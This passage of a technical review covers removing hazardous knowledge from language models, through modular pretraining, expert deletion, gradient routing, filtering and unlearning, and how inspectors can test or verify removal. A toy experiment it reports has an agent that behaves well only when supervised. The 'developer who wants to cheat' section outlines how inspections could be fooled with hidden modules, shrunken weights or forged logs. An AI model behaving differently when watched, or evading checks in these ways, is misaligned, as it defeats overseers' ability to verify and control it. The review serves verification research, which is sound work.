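Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the removable parts as separate modules, one for each dangerous subject. Every layer has a large core network and several small modules, and it adds up the outputs of those that are switched on:

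output = core + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + …

Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, a virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always changes the module but changes the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). General texts train the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core works well with or without one. To remove virology, the developer deletes its module.

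The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared the modular model with five filtered models, one trained only on the general text and four each trained on the general text plus one subject. The modular model came close to matching all five, and training it took a fifth of the computation needed to train them. The modules also worked in combination, so the four modules gave 16 possible versions of the model.

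Matching a filtered model can still leave a good deal of ability. In a smaller test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed some topics and asked how much of an ordinary training run would have given the same performance on them. For one of the removed topics the answer was 61 per cent with modules and 65 per cent with filtering. Much of what helps a model predict a story about deadlines is ordinary English, which it learns from every other story. (Shilov and colleagues calculated their percentages differently, so the two sets are not comparable.)

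The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to five billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. This is encouraging, but larger ordinary models are also better at virology, so the result does not show that a large model with its module removed knows less virology than a small one. The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and the five-billion-weight model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to their settings. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test the effect of then training a model to follow instructions.

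A developer can also train the removable parts separately. *FlexOlmo* (2025) is a language model built from separately trained expert modules. Roland and colleagues tested a simple version. They trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each dangerous subject. With complete labels, this approach did about as well as their own method, but performance fell when they switched on several add-ons at once.

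Separate training has an advantage for inspection that the researchers do not discuss. The owner could give inspectors a cryptographic hash of the base model before training any add-on. If the released file had the same hash, the inspectors would know that training the add-ons had not changed the base model. The modular method could not give them this assurance, because it let half of the dangerous text change the core.

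### Moving knowledge in a finished model

The methods described so far start before or during training, so they don't help with the many powerful models that already exist. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts of finished models, the largest of which had 35 billion weights.

They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has four steps:

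1. Find the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text uses most in comparison with general text. Copy them as new experts, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model further, letting dangerous text change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. Train the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. Delete the new experts, then apply an ordinary unlearning method to some of the remaining weights to suppress what is left.
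4. Put the new experts back for the final stage of training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, and delete them again before release.

The fourth step is included because later training tends to bring back suppressed knowledge. With the new experts in place, much of the knowledge that returns should be stored in them, so deleting them should remove it.

Jin and colleagues measured the results with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The table shows the biology scores after the third step, before the final training.

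| Model | Original | Deletion alone | Deletion and clean-up | Cleaned model with experts put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 71.0% |

The last column is good evidence that the new experts hold much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score by 48.4 points and changed nothing else. In a separate check on Intern-S2, deleting the same number of old experts at random left the score at about 79 per cent, so the effect did not come just from making the model smaller.

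For an inspector, however, the column for deletion alone matters most. Deleting the experts removed about 35 per cent of the original Qwen3.5's above-guessing score on hazardous biology, 33 per cent of Intern-S2's and 16 per cent of Gemma 4's. Most of the knowledge was still in the weights the owner kept. The clean-up then lowered the scores almost to the level of guessing. It changed only expert networks in a few early layers, but the owner kept those weights, so an inspector could not confirm this part of the removal by checking which weights were missing.

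Deletion still seems to have had an effect that the clean-up alone could not. After the final training, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8 per cent with the full procedure and 78.8 per cent with only the clean-up.

These methods sort the text a model reads, but models also learn by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. In a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with one right and one wrong destination, and the trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the wrong destination when supervised and went to it when unsupervised. Gradient routing put the two behaviours in separate modules. After the researchers deleted one module, the agent did fairly well even when they had supervised as little as 1 per cent of the squares.

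*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to language models with 135 million and eight billion weights. Each model has two add-ons, one to keep and one to delete. When the trainers detect unwanted behaviour in one of the model's attempts, they block the update to the add-on they will keep and double the update to the one they will delete, so the total update stays about the same size. The method matters for skills such as hacking, which a model may learn by practising instead of reading.

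### Leaving the data out instead

Filtering is simpler than any of these methods, and with perfect labels it removes knowledge about as well as they do. The main argument for a removable part is that labels are never perfect. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the hazardous material, but only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous. It removes over 8 per cent of the training data, so more than 4 per cent of the training data is harmless material that a developer would lose by using it.

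When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model after 85 per cent of its training. For models with modules, the figure was 60 per cent. The separately trained add-ons did no better than filtering, because the unlabelled half had gone into the base model. A removable part can absorb knowledge from unlabelled text only if it is active while the model trains on that text, so the separately trained add-ons, which are the easiest to inspect, are also more vulnerable to bad labels.

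The other argument is that a filtered model lacks the capability for approved users too, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second model for them. A removable module gives the developer both versions at once, but somebody then has to guard and account for the module. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights. At two bytes each, they fit in a file of about 98 megabytes, which anyone could copy and carry on a memory stick.

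The treaties required most cuts to avoid assembly joints, but a removable module is designed to detach at one. As with a whole model, restoring the capability takes almost no effort while any copy of the module survives. Filtering therefore seems better suited to a ban like the INF Treaty's, which would allow nobody to have the capability. Removable modules make more sense under a rule like START I's, which lets the owner keep some of what it limits, provided that inspectors can account for the modules.

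### Knowledge that overlaps

No method can cleanly remove knowledge that harmless work also needs. In the REX experiments on biology, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of a general-knowledge exam but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in marks. On Intern-S2, the clean-up alone left the score in those subjects at 85.8 per cent, while the full procedure lowered it to 68.2 per cent. Jin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that deletion removes knowledge instead of hiding it, but it also means that a hospital would get a noticeably worse model.

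A model may also be able to work out some of what it has lost. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing only the texts about weapons might leave enough to reconstruct the rest. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model whose dangerous knowledge has been removed could still help a user who pastes dangerous documents into the conversation, as researchers have found with filtered models. They see removal as one safeguard among several. Deleting a module under a treaty would therefore limit what the model can contribute by itself, but a user with the right documents might still get much more help from it.

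### A developer who wants to cheat

All these experiments assume that the developer wants the knowledge to end up in the declared part. There seem to be no published tests with a developer who does not, though it is fairly easy to see how such a developer might keep the knowledge out of that part.

Because the developer controls the masks, it could let dangerous text change the whole model, add a module that also learns the subject, and delete the module in front of inspectors. To keep the remaining model from scoring well on a test of hazardous knowledge, the developer would first have to suppress that knowledge with ordinary unlearning. On Qwen3.5, the clean-up that Jin and colleagues used lowered the biology score from 83.2 to 41.6 per cent without deleting anything. An honest developer using REX got 32.4 per cent. An inspector who saw a module deleted and then a score of around 40 per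 cent would have trouble telling an imperfect removal from a fraudulent one. The clean-up would not be suspicious, because the honest procedure also includes it.

A more careful cheat could build a second, undeclared module. Shilov and colleagues set aside less than 2 per cent of the neurons in each layer, so a hidden module could be small. Roland and colleagues found that they could gradually turn up a module's capability by increasing the weight given to its output. A developer might therefore be able to keep a hidden module with its output turned down almost to nothing, then turn it up later. Inspectors might notice a group of unusually small weights, but only if they knew to look for one and the owner let them see the weights.

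Inspectors can see from the file which weights the owner has deleted, but not which texts changed the weights that remain. Thudi and colleagues found that an owner can forge a training log to hide which texts were used. To trust that the capability is gone, inspectors would need evidence about the training that the owner could not have made up afterwards, or a way to test what the remaining weights can still do.

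## Testing that the capability is gone and what the test costs

Comparing a model's files shows which weights the owner deleted, but not whether the model lost the capability. An inspector can look for any remaining capability by asking the model questions, measuring how much training brings it back, or checking a record of how the owner trained the model. Asking questions takes the fewest resources but is the least reliable.

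### Why a low score proves little

A model can fail every question on a subject and still hold most of what it needs to answer them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically.

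It would have been hard to tell the two models apart just by questioning them. But when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the formerly bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

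Ordinary unlearning usually leaves a similar head start. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that anyone who downloads an unlearned model can reverse the unlearning with a little fine-tuning. Sometimes even fine-tuning is unnecessary. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes researchers who raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7 per cent without changing any weights, compared with 64.4 per cent before the unlearning.

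The capability can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict moves in chess games, then made some of them unlearn how to answer a check, an attack on the king. When ordinary training resumed, still without any training on answering checks, the skill largely came back within 12 training steps. Models that had never been trained to answer checks barely changed.

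The same researchers looked at how well a low score predicts how much training it takes to restore a skill. They took pairs of models that scored near the bottom and asked which would need less training to acquire the skill. Picking the model with the higher score was right 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Picking by a measure based on the models' general progress was right 85 per cent of the time.

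Scores can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the list of choices alone.

### Relearning cost compared with ignorance

The relearning cost is easier to interpret when it is compared with the cost of teaching the subject to a model that never saw the data:

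relearning ratio = training needed after removal / training needed by a model that never saw the data

Both models train on the same texts until they reach the same level. A ratio near one means that the treated model needed about as much training as a model that never learned the capability. A ratio of 0.1 means that it needed only a tenth as much, so it must have kept much of the capability.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their 254-million-weight Wikipedia model after removing biology. They trained each version on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model from which nothing had been removed. The version put through ordinary unlearning needed 13 million tokens of biology. The version trained with masking and a model trained on strictly filtered data each needed 92 million, and a model trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million.

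The table gives the ratios implied by these results and by those of Marosi and Antal, who compared models that had lost a skill with models never trained on it.

| Subject or skill | Method of removal | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Ordinary unlearning | 0.14 |
| Biology | Masking, then deletion | 1.0 |
| Answering a check in chess | Unlearning, or withdrawing the lessons | 0.05–0.2 |
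| Closing rings in molecular notation | Unlearning, or withdrawing the lessons | 0.09–0.25 |
| Subject–verb agreement in web text | Unlearning, or withdrawing the lessons | 0.4–1.25 |

The last row is the weakest evidence because neither method reduced the models' grammar to the level of a model never trained on it.

The best results of 2026 come from models designed so that knowledge can be removed from them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended their earlier work on memorised passages by giving each source of text its own fixed set of neurons. They trained a billion-weight model on web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, then switched off the neurons assigned to the books. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it relearned them at nearly the same rate as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed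 ordinary unlearning within ten steps. Harry Potter is much easier to remove than weapons biology, though, because little else in the training data depends on it.

Roland and colleagues found that their modular models resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, at sizes from 50 million to five billion weights. They briefly retrained every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens for each removed subject. Larger models seemed to resist better, but this was partly because the retraining was a smaller share of their total training. An inspector who used one fixed test for all models would therefore tend to overestimate how well the large ones resist relearning.

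For a finished model that was not built this way, the most promising method is distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating the outputs of an old one. Lee and colleagues found that if they first unlearned a subject and then distilled the result into a model with random weights, the new model kept the wanted abilities but had little or no head start on the unwanted ones. To save computation, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by imitation:

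damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise

Here *α* sets how much of the old model the researchers destroyed, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair then took more computation. At the strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. In a more realistic test, with a finished two-billion-weight model and WMDP, resistance improved but the score on a general-knowledge exam fell by 4.88 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to the small amount of repair training they were able to do.

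### How the ratio can mislead

General damage can raise the ratio, because a model that is worse at everything also learns more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by comparing their masked model with partly trained filtered models that were equally good at general text. In the later stages of relearning, the masked model did no better than the weakly filtered one. Its resistance to relearning was still close to that of a model that had never learned the material, but some of its early lead may have come from slight general damage.

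An owner might also slow relearning on purpose. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes 14 versions of a small news classifier whose outputs were identical and carried no information about the right answers. The versions differed only in the scale of one set of weights. Shrinking those weights to a hundredth of their size cut the energy of the first training signal to a ten-thousandth, so a standard course of retraining would have progressed much more slowly. An owner could shrink weights like these before an inspection and enlarge them afterwards.

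Inspectors can reduce this risk by trying several methods and settings and keeping the fastest result, as Lee and colleagues did. But they can never be sure that they have found the fastest way to relearn the capability, so the relearning time they measure is only an upper limit on the time needed.

A more practical difficulty is that measuring the ratio directly requires training a second model of the same size without the dangerous data, which costs about as much as training the first. Extrapolating from smaller models might work instead. Marosi and Antal used models with up to 431 million weights to fit a formula for how much training relearning takes. When they applied it to models with seven billion weights, the actual amount was between 0.28 and 1.45 times the prediction. The formula is therefore accurate enough to detect a ratio of 0.05, but not to distinguish 0.7 from 1.

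### How long ignorance lasts

Even when the ratio is one, restoring the capability may take little training, because a model that never had it may learn it quickly. In the most ambitious test of this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training data, with no visible harm to unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant to this training, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

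O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. The 305 million tokens were 0.055 per cent of the models' original training data. Marosi and Antal cite work by Rathi and Radford in which fine-tuning on less than 0.2 per cent of the original token count fully restored capability in a filtered medical subject. Those models were smaller and the subject was different, but the comparison suggests that the test in *Deep Ignorance* may have stopped fairly soon before the filtered models would have caught up.

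Marosi and Antal's own results support this. They filtered out 97 per cent of the text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a seven-billion-weight model. When they added Rust text back, the model closed half the gap with an unfiltered model in predicting Rust terms. It needed only 2.1 per cent of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach that level from scratch. Filtering can also leave part of a skill in place. Chess models trained only on games without a single check still picked the move actually played as the best legal reply to a check 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models.

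Researchers have found that the more a model learns about everything else, the less data it needs to learn what its developer withheld. A relearning test is therefore valid only for the version of the model that inspectors tested, and they would have to repeat it whenever the owner trained the model further.

Relearning tests also don't measure what a model can do when it is given documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

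### Checking the record of training

If inspectors could confirm that a model had never trained on the dangerous data, they would not have to rely on the model's behaviour. Researchers have been developing ways to check this since at least 2020. In outline, they work as follows:

1. During training, the owner regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights. It gives the verifier hashes of the checkpoints and of the data, in the order used.
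2. A random draw then picks some segments, the stretches of training between one checkpoint and the next.
3. The owner produces the data and the starting checkpoint for those segments, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
4. The verifier repeats the training for each segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between computers.

The segments to be checked have to be drawn at random after the owner has committed to the hashes, or the owner could falsify only the segments that nobody would check. *SciCheck* (2026) takes its random numbers from a source that does not exist when the owner commits, such as the next block of a public ledger. Earlier schemes checked the segments with the largest changes in the weights, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that later researchers found ways to cheat them. According to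 *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), no method then had a formal guarantee of security.

The verifier also has to check the start and end of the training run. An owner could train on forbidden data before starting the record, so *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* calls for a statistical test that the first weights are random. *Training Witnesses* (2026) includes a check that the finished model is the one the recorded run produced. Even with both checks, the record doesn't cover models the owner trained elsewhere.

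Keeping the owner's data and weights secret is a problem at every step. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) assumes that the owner hands over the full record and leaves confidentiality to future versions. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) arranges the hashes in a tree, so the owner can prove that one batch belongs to the committed data without revealing the rest. But the verifier still sees the weights at each checkpoint it examines, and a checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

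Two technologies could let the owner keep the weights private. Secure hardware is a chip that signs a statement of which program it ran. It usually adds little computation, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and the owner, who holds the chip, may find a way to extract its signing key. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, but producing one usually takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. The scheme in *Training Witnesses* can use either for part of the process and combines it with checks on a sample of the record.

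None of these methods fully solves the problem of forged batches that Thudi and colleagues identified. An owner who hands over hashes during training can't rewrite the record later, but can still log forged batches while training.

### How many segments to check

If an owner falsifies one segment in a thousand, a run of only 1,000 segments contains one false segment. A verifier who checks *k* segments at random has a *k*/1,000 chance of finding it. To be 95 per cent sure of finding it, the verifier has to check 950 segments, which takes nearly as much computation as repeating the whole run.

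Cutting the same run into shorter segments helps a great deal, because the falsified stretch then covers several of them and the verifier needs to hit only one. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and the verifier checks a small share of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Segments in the run | False segments | Checks needed for 95% | Share of training repeated |
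|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | About 2,950 | 3% |

The owner has to save a checkpoint for every segment. At two bytes per weight, 100,000 checkpoints of a model with 6.9 billion weights would take up about 1.4 petabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training. *SciCheck* limits the storage needed by making a draw after each pass through the data, so the owner can delete everything not selected. A segment cannot be shorter than a single update of the weights.

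Slow relearning also reduces how much of the training record a verifier has to check, because a cheat would have to falsify more of it. If a run of 550 billion tokens is divided into 100,000 segments, each segment holds 5.5 million tokens. One pass through the threat-related papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, about 150 million tokens, would fit into 28 segments, and checking 3 per cent of the run would catch it only 57 per cent of the time. If the capability took 0.2 per cent of the tokens to learn, the owner would have to falsify 200 segments, and checking 1.5 per cent of the run would catch it 95 per cent of the time.

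### A worked example

The model in *Deep Ignorance* is a convenient one for comparing costs, because O'Brien and colleagues reported how long some of the work took. The rest of the example depends on these assumptions:

- Training takes six operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb.
- Each GPU, the type of chip used for training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour.
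- The comparison model costs as much as the original.
- The verifier repeats 3 per cent of the run.
- Distillation takes 60 to 80 per cent of the computation for retraining, as it did in much smaller models.
- Relearning takes between 0.2 per cent of the original number of tokens, based on Rathi and Radford, and 13 per cent. After 13 per cent, the Rust model wrote working code nearly as often as an unfiltered one.

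Training then takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion operations, or about 2.3 × 10²².

| Task | GPU-hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 15,800 | $31,600 | Calculated |
| Removal by filtering, before training | 2,880 | $5,760 | Reported: 1.5 days on 80 GPUs |
| Removal by distillation, after training | 9,500–12,600 | $19,000–25,200 | Assumed share |
| One relearning test | 34 | $68 | Reported: 17 hours on two GPUs |
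| Comparison model | 15,800 | $31,600 | Assumed |
| Repeating part of the run | 470 | $940 | Assumed share |
| Relearning, low estimate | 120 | $240 | Scaled up from the test |
| Relearning, high estimate | 2,060 | $4,120 | Assumed share of training |

The table leaves out staff, storage and security. O'Brien and colleagues also estimated that filtering took 0.83 per cent as many operations as training, which would be about 130 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. The reported 2,880 hours are probably a better basis for estimating the cost, because chips rarely run at full speed on this kind of work.

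A relearning test costs very little once a comparison model exists, and checking the record is affordable. Unfortunately, restoring the capability would cost only 1 to 13 per cent as much as training a new model, so a cheat would find it much cheaper than starting again. The high estimate also overstates the cost to a cheat, because the Rust model was training on ordinary text with very little Rust in it.

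Data may be a larger obstacle to relearning than computation. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting good material for relearning could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That expense would slow down an outsider who had downloaded the model but do little to stop the owner, whose filter had already sorted the dangerous documents from the rest.

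### Whether anyone accepts this evidence

It is unclear whether any regulator, auditor or laboratory yet accepts a relearning test or a sampled training record as proof that a capability is gone. Several people who wrote *Deep Ignorance* work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but the paper is research and does not commit the government to accepting either kind of evidence. It cites earlier arguments that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

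Several leading developers had said by August 2025 that they filtered harmful material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering worked.
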